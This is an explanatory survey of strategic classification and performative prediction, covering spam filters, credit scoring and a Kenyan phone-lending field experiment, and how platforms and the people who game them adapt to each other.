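# Platforms and the agents that game them: mutual adaptation and the limits of prediction

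## Platforms, outside agents and the terms of the game

Many organisations use automated systems to make decisions that other people want to influence. A search engine ranks web pages, an email provider filters messages, and a bank scores loan applications. The *platform* is the organisation that deploys such a system and can update it. An *outside agent* is a person, firm or program that changes its own behaviour to alter what the platform's system does. An outside agent is also called a *counter-optimiser*, because it optimises against a system that is itself optimising something, such as the relevance of search results or the profit on loans.

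Platforms and outside agents adapt to each other, sometimes for years. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this pattern in email spam. Simple statistical filters worked well at first. Spammers then learned to add innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to detect these tricks, and spammers found new ones. Methods that merely keep up with changing data do not solve the problem, because the data change in response to the filter.

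Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, which *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) quotes in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that if schools admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

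### What each side wants, sees and can change

Search companies want to put useful pages at the top of their results, and site owners want their own pages there. Owners control the text of their pages, the links between them and the number of pages they publish. Google lists ways they abuse this control, such as repeating keywords unnaturally, buying links, printing white text on a white background, or generating large numbers of pages that add nothing for readers. Its definition of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Google looks for violations with automated systems and some human review, and an offending site may drop in the rankings or disappear from them. Owners can watch their own rank, and Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* explains that the company publicly describes its ranking factors so that web creators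 know what it rewards. The owner of a good page has little conflict with Google, because both want people to find the page. Google also accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising, provided the site marks them so that they carry no ranking credit.

Email is similar, though the worst senders are more hostile. The provider tries to deliver the mail people want and stop the rest. Senders include shops and newsletters as well as criminals, and they can change their wording, links, addresses and volume. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains the rules and feedback for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. When Gmail rejects a message for breaking the rules, it returns a code and a reason. Senders can also look up the share of their mail that recipients report as spam, which they should keep below 0.1% and never let reach 0.3%. This feedback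 helps an honest shop fix its set-up. A spammer can read the same codes, but the ones Google lists concern technical matters such as proof of the sender's identity, and probably reveal little about how the filter assesses a message's content.

However much they know, spammers are also limited by the need to keep their messages effective. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message so far that it no longer sells the product. Hardt and colleagues likewise observe that removing the link from a message meant to lead people to malicious software defeats its purpose. Nearly every model of these contests accounts for what an agent loses by changing its behaviour.

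The two sides' interests overlap most in lending. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and applicants want the loan. Nearly all lenders in the United States use FICO credit scores, and FICO publishes the rough weights: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. An applicant who knows this can pay bills on time and reduce debts. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, the applicant could instead sign up for a large number of credit cards to raise the score with little effort. An applicant could also misstate their income on the form. The bank makes its decision using the score and the form, and finds out only later who repays.

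Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, put numbers on this. In their main simulations a bank gains 10 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 50 on one that fails. A loan is worth 50 to the applicant either way. Faking a better application costs the applicant 1, and really becoming a better risk costs 5. Take an unqualified applicant and a moderately strict bank that cannot detect faking:

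- If the applicant fakes, the applicant ends up with 49 and the bank with −50.
- If the applicant improves, the applicant ends up with 45 and the bank with 10.

Both sides do well from honest improvement, but the applicant prefers to fake because faking saves 4 units. If the bank could detect faking, the applicant would lose 1 unit by faking and gain 45 by improving, and most of the conflict would disappear. How far the two sides' interests diverge therefore depends partly on what the platform can detect.

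In the same model, an applicant can also adapt in self-defence. Suppose the bank is so strict that it turns away people who would repay. A sound applicant who does nothing gets no loan, and the bank forgoes its 10. If the applicant spends 5 on a still stronger application, they get the loan. The bank is then no worse off than if it had judged the applicant correctly at the start, but the applicant has spent 5 because of the bank's mistake. Couto and colleagues measure the "social cost" of a strict rule by the share of sound applicants who have to do this. Not every counter-optimiser is a cheat, since people also resist systems that they consider harmful, often in groups.

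*Strategic classification*, the field that studies such cases, examines classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money changing their features to get a favourable result. Hardt and colleagues, who founded the field, assumed that the changes were cosmetic, so that an applicant who moved from "reject" to "accept" was no better a risk than before. Later authors separate two kinds of change. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) defines improvement actions as those that raise both the observable features and the true attributes behind them, and gaming actions as those that raise only the observable features. Which one people choose depends heavily on how much effort or money each takes. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), when improvement takes little, applicants choose it before manipulation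 becomes worthwhile, which happens only near the threshold. When improvement takes enough effort or money, everyone who acts at all manipulates.

Whether changes are cosmetic or real affects where a platform should set its threshold. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares three thresholds for a classifier with a single feature. The lowest is best when nobody reacts. If people react with purely cosmetic changes, the platform should raise the threshold by exactly the most that an applicant would be willing to raise the feature, so that the same people pass as before. If the changes bring real improvement, the best threshold lies between these two or coincides with one of them, since some of the people who raise their feature also become better risks. This result assumes that the link between features and outcomes stays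 the same when people change their features, which is plausible for coursework or professional training but plainly false for the attic full of books.

### A filter, a spammer and a cycle

A small invented game introduces the rest of the vocabulary. A filter can inspect either the text of a message or its links, but not both. A spammer can hide spam in either place. Spam that gets through is worth 4 to the spammer if it is in the text and 2 if it is in the links. Caught spam is worth nothing, and the platform loses whatever the spammer gains.

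| | Spam in the text | Spam in the links |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter inspects text** | platform 0, spammer 0 | platform −2, spammer 2 |
| **Filter inspects links** | platform −4, spammer 4 | platform 0, spammer 0 |

A *best response* is the action that serves a side best, given what the other side does. Suppose the spammer is using the text. The platform's best response is to inspect text, which reduces its loss to 0. The spammer's best response is then to move to the links and collect 2. When the platform responds by inspecting links, the spammer returns to the text and collects 4, and the platform goes back to inspecting text, which restarts the cycle. If each of the four combinations lasts one round, the spammer collects 6 per cycle. The cycle continues indefinitely because, in every combination, one side can do better by switching.

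Each side follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, including how to update after what it observes. "Inspect text" is an action, whereas "inspect whichever place the last successful spam came through" is a policy, and so is "switch hiding places after getting caught". Together, those two policies produce the cycle above, but a different pair might not.

To try to escape the cycle, the platform can make itself harder to anticipate by using a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it tosses a fair coin before each message to decide whether to inspect the text or the links. Spam in the text now earns the spammer 2 on average (half of 4), and spam in the links earns 1, so the spammer's best response is to use the text every time. But the platform's best response to that is to inspect the text every time. The pair of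 strategies is therefore still unstable, even though the coin makes the platform less predictable.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. None of the four cells in the table is an equilibrium, because in each of them one side would gain by switching. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the platform inspects text two times in three. Some equilibrium had to exist, because *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), which describes an equilibrium as a set of strategies that counters itself, proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if the players may randomise.

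So far, no player has had to reveal its strategy before the others choose. Often, however, one side, the *leader*, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the *follower*, observes it and responds. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader makes the commitment that is best for it given the follower's best response. The leader's payoff there is its *Stackelberg value*. Hardt and colleagues model classification in this way. The platform publishes its classifier, and each person then decides whether to change. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is a gain of 2. A rejected person therefore makes the lowest-cost change that would win acceptance if its cost is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

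In the spam game, committing first to a single action is a disadvantage. A platform that commits to inspecting text loses 2 per message, because the spammer hides in the links, and one that commits to inspecting links loses 4. A spammer who had to announce a hiding place would earn nothing. Either side does better moving first if it can commit to a set of probabilities instead of a single action.

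The spam game simplifies a good deal by treating the contest as *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. This describes a spammer and a filter fairly well but fits a loan applicant badly. Hardt and colleagues set aside earlier zero-sum models because there are almost always cases in which both sides should do well, such as a good student getting into a good college.

### Three separate questions

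The question of where such a contest will end up can mean three different things, and the answers can differ within a single game.

The spam game has an equilibrium, a resting point that Nash's theorem guarantees in any finite game, but this can be of limited use. Dalvi and colleagues note that the number of possible filters grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 distinct messages and 2 to the power of 1,024 ways of sorting them into spam and not spam, a number with 309 digits. Finding an equilibrium in a game that large is generally infeasible. An equilibrium strategy also assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues consider highly unrealistic for spam. They instead studied alternating moves, in which the spammer makes the best response to a filter and the filter then makes the best response to the spammer.

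The cycle of best responses does not reach the equilibrium, even on average. Over a full cycle the filter inspects text half the time and links the other half, but in equilibrium it inspects text two-thirds of the time. Other ways of adapting do better. In *fictitious play*, each side responds to the overall frequencies of the other's past moves, not just to the latest move. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) cites proofs that in games of this type the long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium.

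Foster and Young consider matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The spam game has the same structure with unequal stakes. When both players know all the payoffs, each can work out the equilibrium, and hence the probability of each of the other's moves if both play it. When the payoffs are private, the players have only past behaviour to go on. Foster and Young prove that there are then games in which perfectly rational players fail to learn to predict one another's probabilities, whatever learning rule they use. A player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change course, and the prediction fails. The players may keep predicting wrongly even while their average play settles towards equilibrium.

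## Equilibrium when both sides move at once and when the platform moves first

In the spam game, spam that gets through is worth 4 to the spammer if it is hidden in the text and 2 if it is hidden in the links. Let p be the probability that the filter inspects the text. Spam in the text gets through only when the filter inspects the links, so it earns 4(1 − p) on average. Spam in the links earns 2p. If one of these amounts were larger, the spammer would always use that hiding place, and the platform would respond by always inspecting it. In a mixed equilibrium, the two amounts must therefore be equal, which gives p = 2/3.

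Let q be the probability that the spammer uses the text. The platform loses 2(1 − q) per message if it inspects text and 4q if it inspects links, and these losses are equal at q = 1/3. When both sides play their equilibrium probabilities, the platform loses 4/3 per message on average. It would lose 2 with either its best fixed inspection or the fair coin if the spammer chose the best response.

### Payoffs, mixes and the order of moves

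The filter's probability of 2/3 came entirely from the spammer's payoffs. Suppose that spam in the text now carries a fraud that costs the platform 10 per message, while the spammer still earns 4 from it. In equilibrium the platform inspects text no more often than before, because the equation for p has not changed. The spammer's mix changes instead. Solving 2(1 − q) = 10q gives q = 1/6, so the spammer uses the text half as often as before. If the platform inspected text more than two times in three, the spammer would move entirely to the links. To play its equilibrium mix, a platform therefore has to know what spam is worth to the spammer, which is harder to find out than its own losses.

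In the original game, it makes no difference who moves first, provided that the leader can commit to a mix. If the platform announces p in advance, the spammer takes the larger of 4(1 − p) and 2p. The platform minimizes this amount by choosing p = 2/3, and it loses 4/3, as before. If the spammer announces q instead, its best choice is 1/3, which also yields 4/3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this result to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The leader reveals only the probabilities and must keep each random draw secret until the other side has acted.

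The version with fraud is not zero-sum, and there the order of moves does matter. If both sides move at once, the platform loses 5/3 per message. If the platform instead commits to inspecting text slightly more than two-thirds of the time, the spammer does better in the links, and the platform's loss falls to just over 4/3. But once the spammer has chosen the links, the platform would prefer to inspect links every time. A spammer who expects that switch will go back to the text, which removes the advantage, so the platform gains from moving first only if it can commit to not reacting.

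### Prediction games

A real filter assigns weights to thousands of words rather than choosing between two places to look, and senders can rewrite their messages in countless ways. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, modelled this as a game in which both sides choose at the same time. Christian Kanzow later found an error in the proof of their main theorem, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced it with a corrected version.

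In this model, the platform is penalized for classification errors and for large weights. The penalty on weights keeps the filter from relying too heavily on details of the training data. The senders, whom the model treats as a single player, incur a loss whenever the filter scores a message as spam, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the original message and the rewritten one. The game is not zero-sum, because the effort a spammer puts into rewriting does not benefit the platform.

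An equilibrium exists if both sides' costs are smooth and convex and their choices lie within bounded sets. For it to be the only one, the two sides' losses must also have the same curvature, and the two penalties must be strong enough in combination. There is also a technical condition on how the costs of changing different messages may interact. In the simplest case, where all messages count equally, the penalties are strong enough if the product of their strengths exceeds 1. If the senders' penalty has strength 8, a platform penalty above 1/8 is enough. If rewriting gets easier and the senders' penalty drops to 2, the platform's has to be above 1/2 to meet this condition, which means fitting the filter less closely to old mail.

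Uniqueness matters in practice because, if there are two equilibria, the platform may play its part in one while the senders play their part in the other, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues checked the condition by running their algorithms repeatedly from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The runs always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product of the penalties was up to four times smaller than the condition requires. When the product was eight or sixteen times too small, some runs failed to settle or moved toward different equilibria.

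They then tested the equilibrium filters on four collections of email, gathered between 1999 and 2010. Their measure combines the share of flagged messages that really are spam with the share of spam that the filter catches, and a perfect filter scores 1. In one test the senders made exactly the changes that the model predicts:

| | Senders change nothing | Senders make equilibrium changes |
|---|---|---|
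| **Email provider's mail, ordinary filter** | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| **Email provider's mail, equilibrium filter** | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| **Mailing lists, ordinary filter** | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| **Mailing lists, equilibrium filter** | 0.984 | 0.976 |

The equilibrium filter gives up some performance when there is no attack in order to do better under attack. This trade-off was favorable on the mailing lists but less so on the provider's mail, where the filter lost 0.033 without an attack and gained 0.013 under attack.

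In the more realistic test, which used no simulated spammers, Brückner and colleagues trained filters on the oldest messages in each collection and tested them on 20 successive batches of later mail. The equilibrium version of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, did significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. It also beat a worst-case filter, built on the assumption that spammers delete the 25 words whose loss harms the filter most, by 57 to 3. This last result is evidence against assuming that spammers only want to harm the filter, since the worst-case filter defends against attacks that would not benefit them.

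However, real spammers had written those later messages to get past other filters. The test shows that equilibrium filters stay effective on later mail, but not how spammers would have responded to them. The advantage was also small on a collection that covered only a few months, and it shrank as the training sets grew. Computation took up to 150 times as long. The most awkward limitation is that the whole equilibrium depends on how much senders lose by rewriting their messages. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate that value from recent mail and had to choose it themselves.

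Simultaneous moves are a reasonable model if neither side sees the other's choice in advance. If senders can study the filter before they write, the platform in effect moves first. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, by Brückner and Scheffer, analyses this case. For each candidate filter, the platform works out how senders would respond, then picks the filter that does best after that response. Brückner and colleagues consider this model usually too pessimistic for email, because providers do not fully disclose their filters.

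### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues also model the platform as the leader, and they study how close an algorithm can get to the best possible outcome. A cost function c(x, y) gives the cost to a person with features x of presenting features y. The person chooses y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where f is the published classifier, with outputs 1 and −1 as before. The platform wants its decisions, made after people have changed their features, to match the correct decisions for their original features. Hardt and colleagues call the largest share of correct decisions that any classifier can achieve the *strategic maximum*.

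Their main theorem concerns *separable* costs. In the simplest case, every set of features y has a price g(y), and moving from x to y costs g(y) − g(x) if y has the higher price and nothing otherwise. For example, someone with 50 books who wants 100 has to pay for 50 more, but can throw books away for free.

Separable costs make the platform's problem much easier. Suppose the platform accepts some complicated set of applications, and the lowest price in the set is s. Anyone whose own features have a price above s − 2 can reach the application priced at s for less than the gain of 2 from acceptance, and will do so. Who ends up accepted therefore depends only on s, so the platform loses nothing by switching to a simple rule that accepts every application with a price of s or more.

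That leaves only the number s to choose. The algorithm takes a sample of people whose correct label the platform knows, tries each relevant value of s, predicts who would pass after gaming, and keeps the value that gives the fewest mistakes. Hardt and colleagues prove that with enough examples the result is, with high probability, as close to the strategic maximum as the platform likes. The number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially with the precision the platform demands. This holds even if the correct rule is so complicated that no efficient algorithm could learn it, because gaming blurs the distinctions that made the rule hard to learn.

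Hardt and colleagues prove that getting close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard for general cost functions, which means that no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if the platform knows every person's correct label, and even if costs behave like ordinary distances. The algorithm for separable costs still works in the intermediate case where the cost function is the minimum of k separable ones, as when an applicant can choose among k ways of gaming, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

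*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, with separable costs, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. (*PAC-learning* is the theory of how many examples a learner needs.) This fits the example of the books, but not an applicant who could move house from one district to another, since moving costs money both ways.

An algorithm that uses inaccurate costs may still do better than one that ignores them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to 15 features, deliberately gave their algorithm distorted versions of them, and computed how spammers would respond under the original costs. The algorithm beat an ordinary support vector machine even when there was little gaming.

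*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) returns to this set-up with a method that handles any convex cost, including squared distances. Gaming reduced the accuracy of a classifier that ignored it from 81% to about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new method, given the correct cost function, reached about 80% as long as the squared-distance part made up at least a fifth of the cost. In both experiments a formula generated the gaming, so they show what happens if people respond as the model assumes.

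### A lender's threshold

Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 1, and those with a true score of 0.6 or more will repay. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant. Raising the score costs 5 per unit and does nothing to make the person a better risk. Nobody will spend more than 1, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bank's choices look like this:

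| Threshold | Who gets a loan | Unqualified people who get one (share of all applicants) | Qualified people who have to pay (share of all applicants) | Average spending per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | true score above 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | true score above 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | true score above 0.6 | 0% | 20% | 0.25 |

A threshold of 0.8 makes the bank's decisions perfectly accurate again, but half of the qualified applicants now have to pay to get a loan they already deserved. Someone with a true score of 0.61 spends 0.95 to get a loan worth 1. The last column shows the rule's *social burden*, which is the average amount qualified people spend to be recognised as qualified.

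Spending on gaming averages 0.1 per applicant at all three thresholds, but the applicants who spend are different. At 0.6 they are all unqualified, and at 0.8 they are all qualified. The bank's accuracy improves because it has shifted the cost of gaming onto qualified applicants, which a measure of accuracy doesn't capture.

The bank also has to commit to its threshold. Suppose that one applicant in ten never adjusts their score, perhaps because they have not heard of the rule. At a threshold of 0.8, the bank wrongly rejects the non-adjusters with true scores between 0.6 and 0.8, who are 2% of all applicants. Once the applications are in, the bank knows that anyone with a score of 0.65 is one of these people, since everyone else in that range has moved up to 0.8. It would make no mistakes if it now lowered the threshold to 0.6. But if future applicants expect this leniency, nine in ten of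 those with true scores between 0.4 and 0.6 will raise their scores to 0.6, and the bank will wrongly accept these people, who are 18% of all applicants. The bank therefore does best by committing to the 0.8 threshold, even though it will reject some people it knows are qualified.

Routine retraining can break such a commitment without anyone deciding to. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, note that a standard model trained on data from people responding to a well-designed rule may learn a different rule and so leave the equilibrium. The model treats behaviour as fixed, even though that behaviour depended on the old rule. Publishing a rule is therefore not enough to make a platform the leader. Zrnic and colleagues show that the agents can lead if the platform updates faster than they do.

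### When gaming costs some people more than others

The bank's threshold of 0.8 worked because every applicant had the same cost of raising a score. Now suppose that this cost is 5 per unit for half of the applicants and 10 for the other half, who have less time or know less about the system. The second group can raise their scores by at most 0.1, so the right threshold for them is 0.7, while it is still 0.8 for the first group.

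No single threshold classifies everyone correctly, and every threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 misclassifies 5% of all applicants. At 0.7 the errors are all loans to unqualified people for whom gaming is easy, while at 0.8 they are all rejections of qualified people for whom it is hard. A bank that cares only about its overall error rate has no reason to prefer either. At 0.75 the two groups have equal error rates, but this is less fair than it sounds, because one group's errors are undeserved loans and the other's are undeserved refusals.

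A good classifier is also harder to find when groups face different costs. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for a small number of groups with separable costs, but only if those costs satisfy an extra condition, which holds automatically when all groups face the same costs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* finds that adding a mild penalty for socially harmful outcomes during training improved social outcomes with little or no loss of accuracy.

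The platform can even benefit when some people can raise their scores more easily than others. If those people are mostly good borrowers, a raised score is itself a sign of quality, as in the economist Michael Spence's theory that a degree can signal ability. But if the ability to game has little to do with what the platform wants to know, a high score may mean either a good borrower or just a skilled gamer, and the platform has to give the score less weight.

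### A field experiment in Kenya

All of these models require an estimate of how hard it is to game a decision rule, and until recently researchers had mostly assumed one. Björkegren and colleagues measured this difficulty, built decision rules from the measurements, and tested the rules on people who could earn money by gaming them. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this.

Their setting was digital credit, in which a phone app scores loan applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Gaming was already a problem. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them, such as their income. Working with the Busara Center,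 a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, and offered each participant a new challenge every week.

In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening. The researchers varied the behaviour and the payment at random, and used the responses to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. In their model, changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c measures this difficulty. Someone paid b per unit will then change the behaviour by b/c.

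The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates c, in US cents, at 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Paying one cent per text or call should therefore produce about 29 extra texts, two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call a week. Simple behaviours, such as the average length of calls, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much call length varied.

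Gaming ability also differed between people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, estimates that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for a participant at the 90th percentile of ability as for one at the 10th. Participants who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 10%, so most of the variation came from things the survey did not capture. The estimates are direct evidence that gaming ability is unequal, but they do not show which kinds of people lose out as a result. A lender also could not easily correct for a difference it cannot observe.

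The researchers then built two kinds of rule for each trait, using at most three behaviours in each rule. They built the ordinary kind with LASSO, a standard method for selecting the most predictive features. The ordinary rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The robust kind accounted for how people would respond to the rule. For income, it kept most of the reward for calls, cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

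In the final weeks participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. The experiment randomized which kind of rule they faced and whether they saw it. Those who saw it got the formula in plain language and sliders for calculating their earnings. Disclosure made the ordinary rules perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points). It made the robust rules perform 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2), a decline 59% smaller (standard error 18.7). The paper's 2020 version, whose percentages differ slightly, gives the errors in money. The average error was $4.00 for secret ordinary rules, $4.93 for disclosed ordinary rules and $4.31 for disclosed robust rules, when a typical payout was about $3.

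The evidence on how people gamed the rules is weaker. According to Björkegren and colleagues, participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded. But both changes were small compared with the statistical noise, and the comparison of disclosed rules used fewer than 500 person-weeks of data. The rules were also poor predictors from the start. The three behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence test scores, though they predicted overall phone activity much better.

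A lender that wanted to copy the method would need a cheaper way to measure costs than months of randomised payments. In the 2020 version, 177 experts and other respondents guessed how Kenyans would react to the incentives. They underestimated the costs, but their guesses correlated at 0.75 with the measured values. Asking people hypothetical questions gave cruder estimates. Björkegren and colleagues report that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts according to the survey, but nearly 14 times as hard according to the experiment. Even so, their model predicts that a disclosed income rule based on the survey would have an average error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for the one based on measured costs. They did not try the survey-based rule on participants.

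The experiment did not test how lenders and borrowers adapt to each other over time. It compared its robust rules with ordinary rules that stayed fixed, but a real lender would retrain its model as borrowers adapted. The rules were linear and short enough for people to read, unlike many that lenders use. The researchers held focus groups to find the best tricks and discussed them with participants at enrolment, but each challenge lasted only a week, whereas the man with the 30 SIM cards had months to study one rule.

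## Repeated retraining: when the loop settles, cycles or becomes unpredictable

Suppose a platform retrains its model every month on data from people who were reacting to the previous month's model. Once the platform deploys the new model, people react to that instead, so the next batch of data no longer matches the data used to fit it. Over repeated retraining, the model may settle, cycle, or change in ways that are very hard to forecast.

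### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction of crime in one district instead makes crime there less likely, because the police send more patrols.

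The framework maps each model, with parameters θ, to a distribution D(θ) of people's features and outcomes once the platform uses that model. The same model always produces the same distribution. To retrain, the platform finds the model with the smallest average loss (a measure of error) on D(θ), deploys it, and repeats the process. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

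A model that consists of a single number is enough to see what can happen. Say the platform predicts an average outcome, and the outcome then turns out to be 1 plus e times the prediction. Retraining gives: new model = 1 + e × old model. Starting from 0, the models run as follows:

| e | Next four models | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | oscillates towards 2/3 |
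| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | swings ever more widely |

When e is positive, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling, like the bank's, and the models approach the stable value from one side. When e is negative, the prediction is partly self-defeating, like the police force's, and each new model overshoots the stable value. Even when e = −1.5, there is a stable model at 0.4. A platform that started there would stay there, but each retraining multiplies any distance from it by 1.5.

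Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result with three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they provoke are at most εd apart.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

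Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. With squared error, β and γ are both 2 in the one-number example, so the condition holds when e is between −1 and 1. Curvature matters because, when the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the assumptions can be dropped. Without curvature, for example, the retrained model can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data depend on the model.

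The bank from the previous section runs into this problem. Its applicants will repay if their true score is at least 0.6. Nine in ten will raise their score by up to 0.2 to reach the threshold, and the rest never adjust. Suppose the bank eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected. Each month it picks the threshold, in steps of 0.01, that would have made the fewest mistakes on the latest applications.

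If the bank starts with a threshold of 0.80, it moves to 0.60, because that would have let in the qualified people who never adjust. Unqualified applicants then gather at exactly 0.60, so the bank would have done better with 0.61. Next month they gather at 0.61, and the bank raises the threshold again. By the time it reaches 0.69, nearly half of the people gathered there are qualified, and rejecting them all has become slightly worse than accepting them all. The bank returns to 0.60 and the cycle repeats. Over these ten months, the bank misclassifies an average of 14.4% of applicants, compared with 2% if it had stayed at 0.80.

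The applicants react mildly, since moving the threshold by 0.01 changes their scores by less than 0.004 on average. The cycle comes from the bank's own objective, which is to minimize the number of mistakes. A count of mistakes has no curvature, so a slight change in the data can move the best threshold from 0.69 to 0.60. For losses that are already smooth and convex, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on the model's parameters, similar to the penalty on large weights in Brückner and colleagues' spam filters.

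This theory can be applied without knowing what people want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes the data respond smoothly, whereas strategic classification works out the response from people's aims. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory to larger models by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is a natural change because people react to predictions and never see the parameters.

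### A stable model may not be the best one

A stable model has the smallest loss of any model on the data that result from deploying it. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. Perdomo and colleagues point out that in strategic classification, the performatively optimal model is the one the platform chooses in the Stackelberg equilibrium.

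They distinguish the stable model from the optimal one with the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X equals 1 or −1. When X is 1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ, but the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ. When X is −1, the signs after ½ are reversed. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable model and about 0.33 for the optimal one.

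For X = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model, so called only because it minimizes the platform's loss, forecasts 83%, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. A bank in a similar position could improve its accuracy by overstating the risk of its riskiest customers, since the resulting high interest rates would push more of them into default.

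The gap between stable and optimal models is small if people react weakly (small ε) and the loss is strongly curved (large γ). Perdomo and colleagues bound the gap by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data.

They also simulated a lender, using the records of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. A gradual method, which takes one small step per round, also converged for small ε, even though ε always exceeded the limit in the corresponding theorem. The theorems' conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, at least here. A formula produced the applicants' responses, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real borrowers react.

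### Step size and influence

A platform can sometimes make a diverging loop settle by moving only part of the way to the retrained model. With e = −1.5, going half the distance each time gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, which approaches the stable value of 0.4. This works because the full steps overshoot that value. If e is above 1, even tiny steps lead away from it.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several platforms that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and then move it by trading. In their setting, the outcome shifts against the forecasts, in proportion to the platforms' combined influence. Only one set of models is stable, and it is also optimal. Under some technical conditions, the platforms reach it if they update in steps that are small enough for their level of influence. But for any fixed step size, enough combined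 influence can make the models change chaotically.

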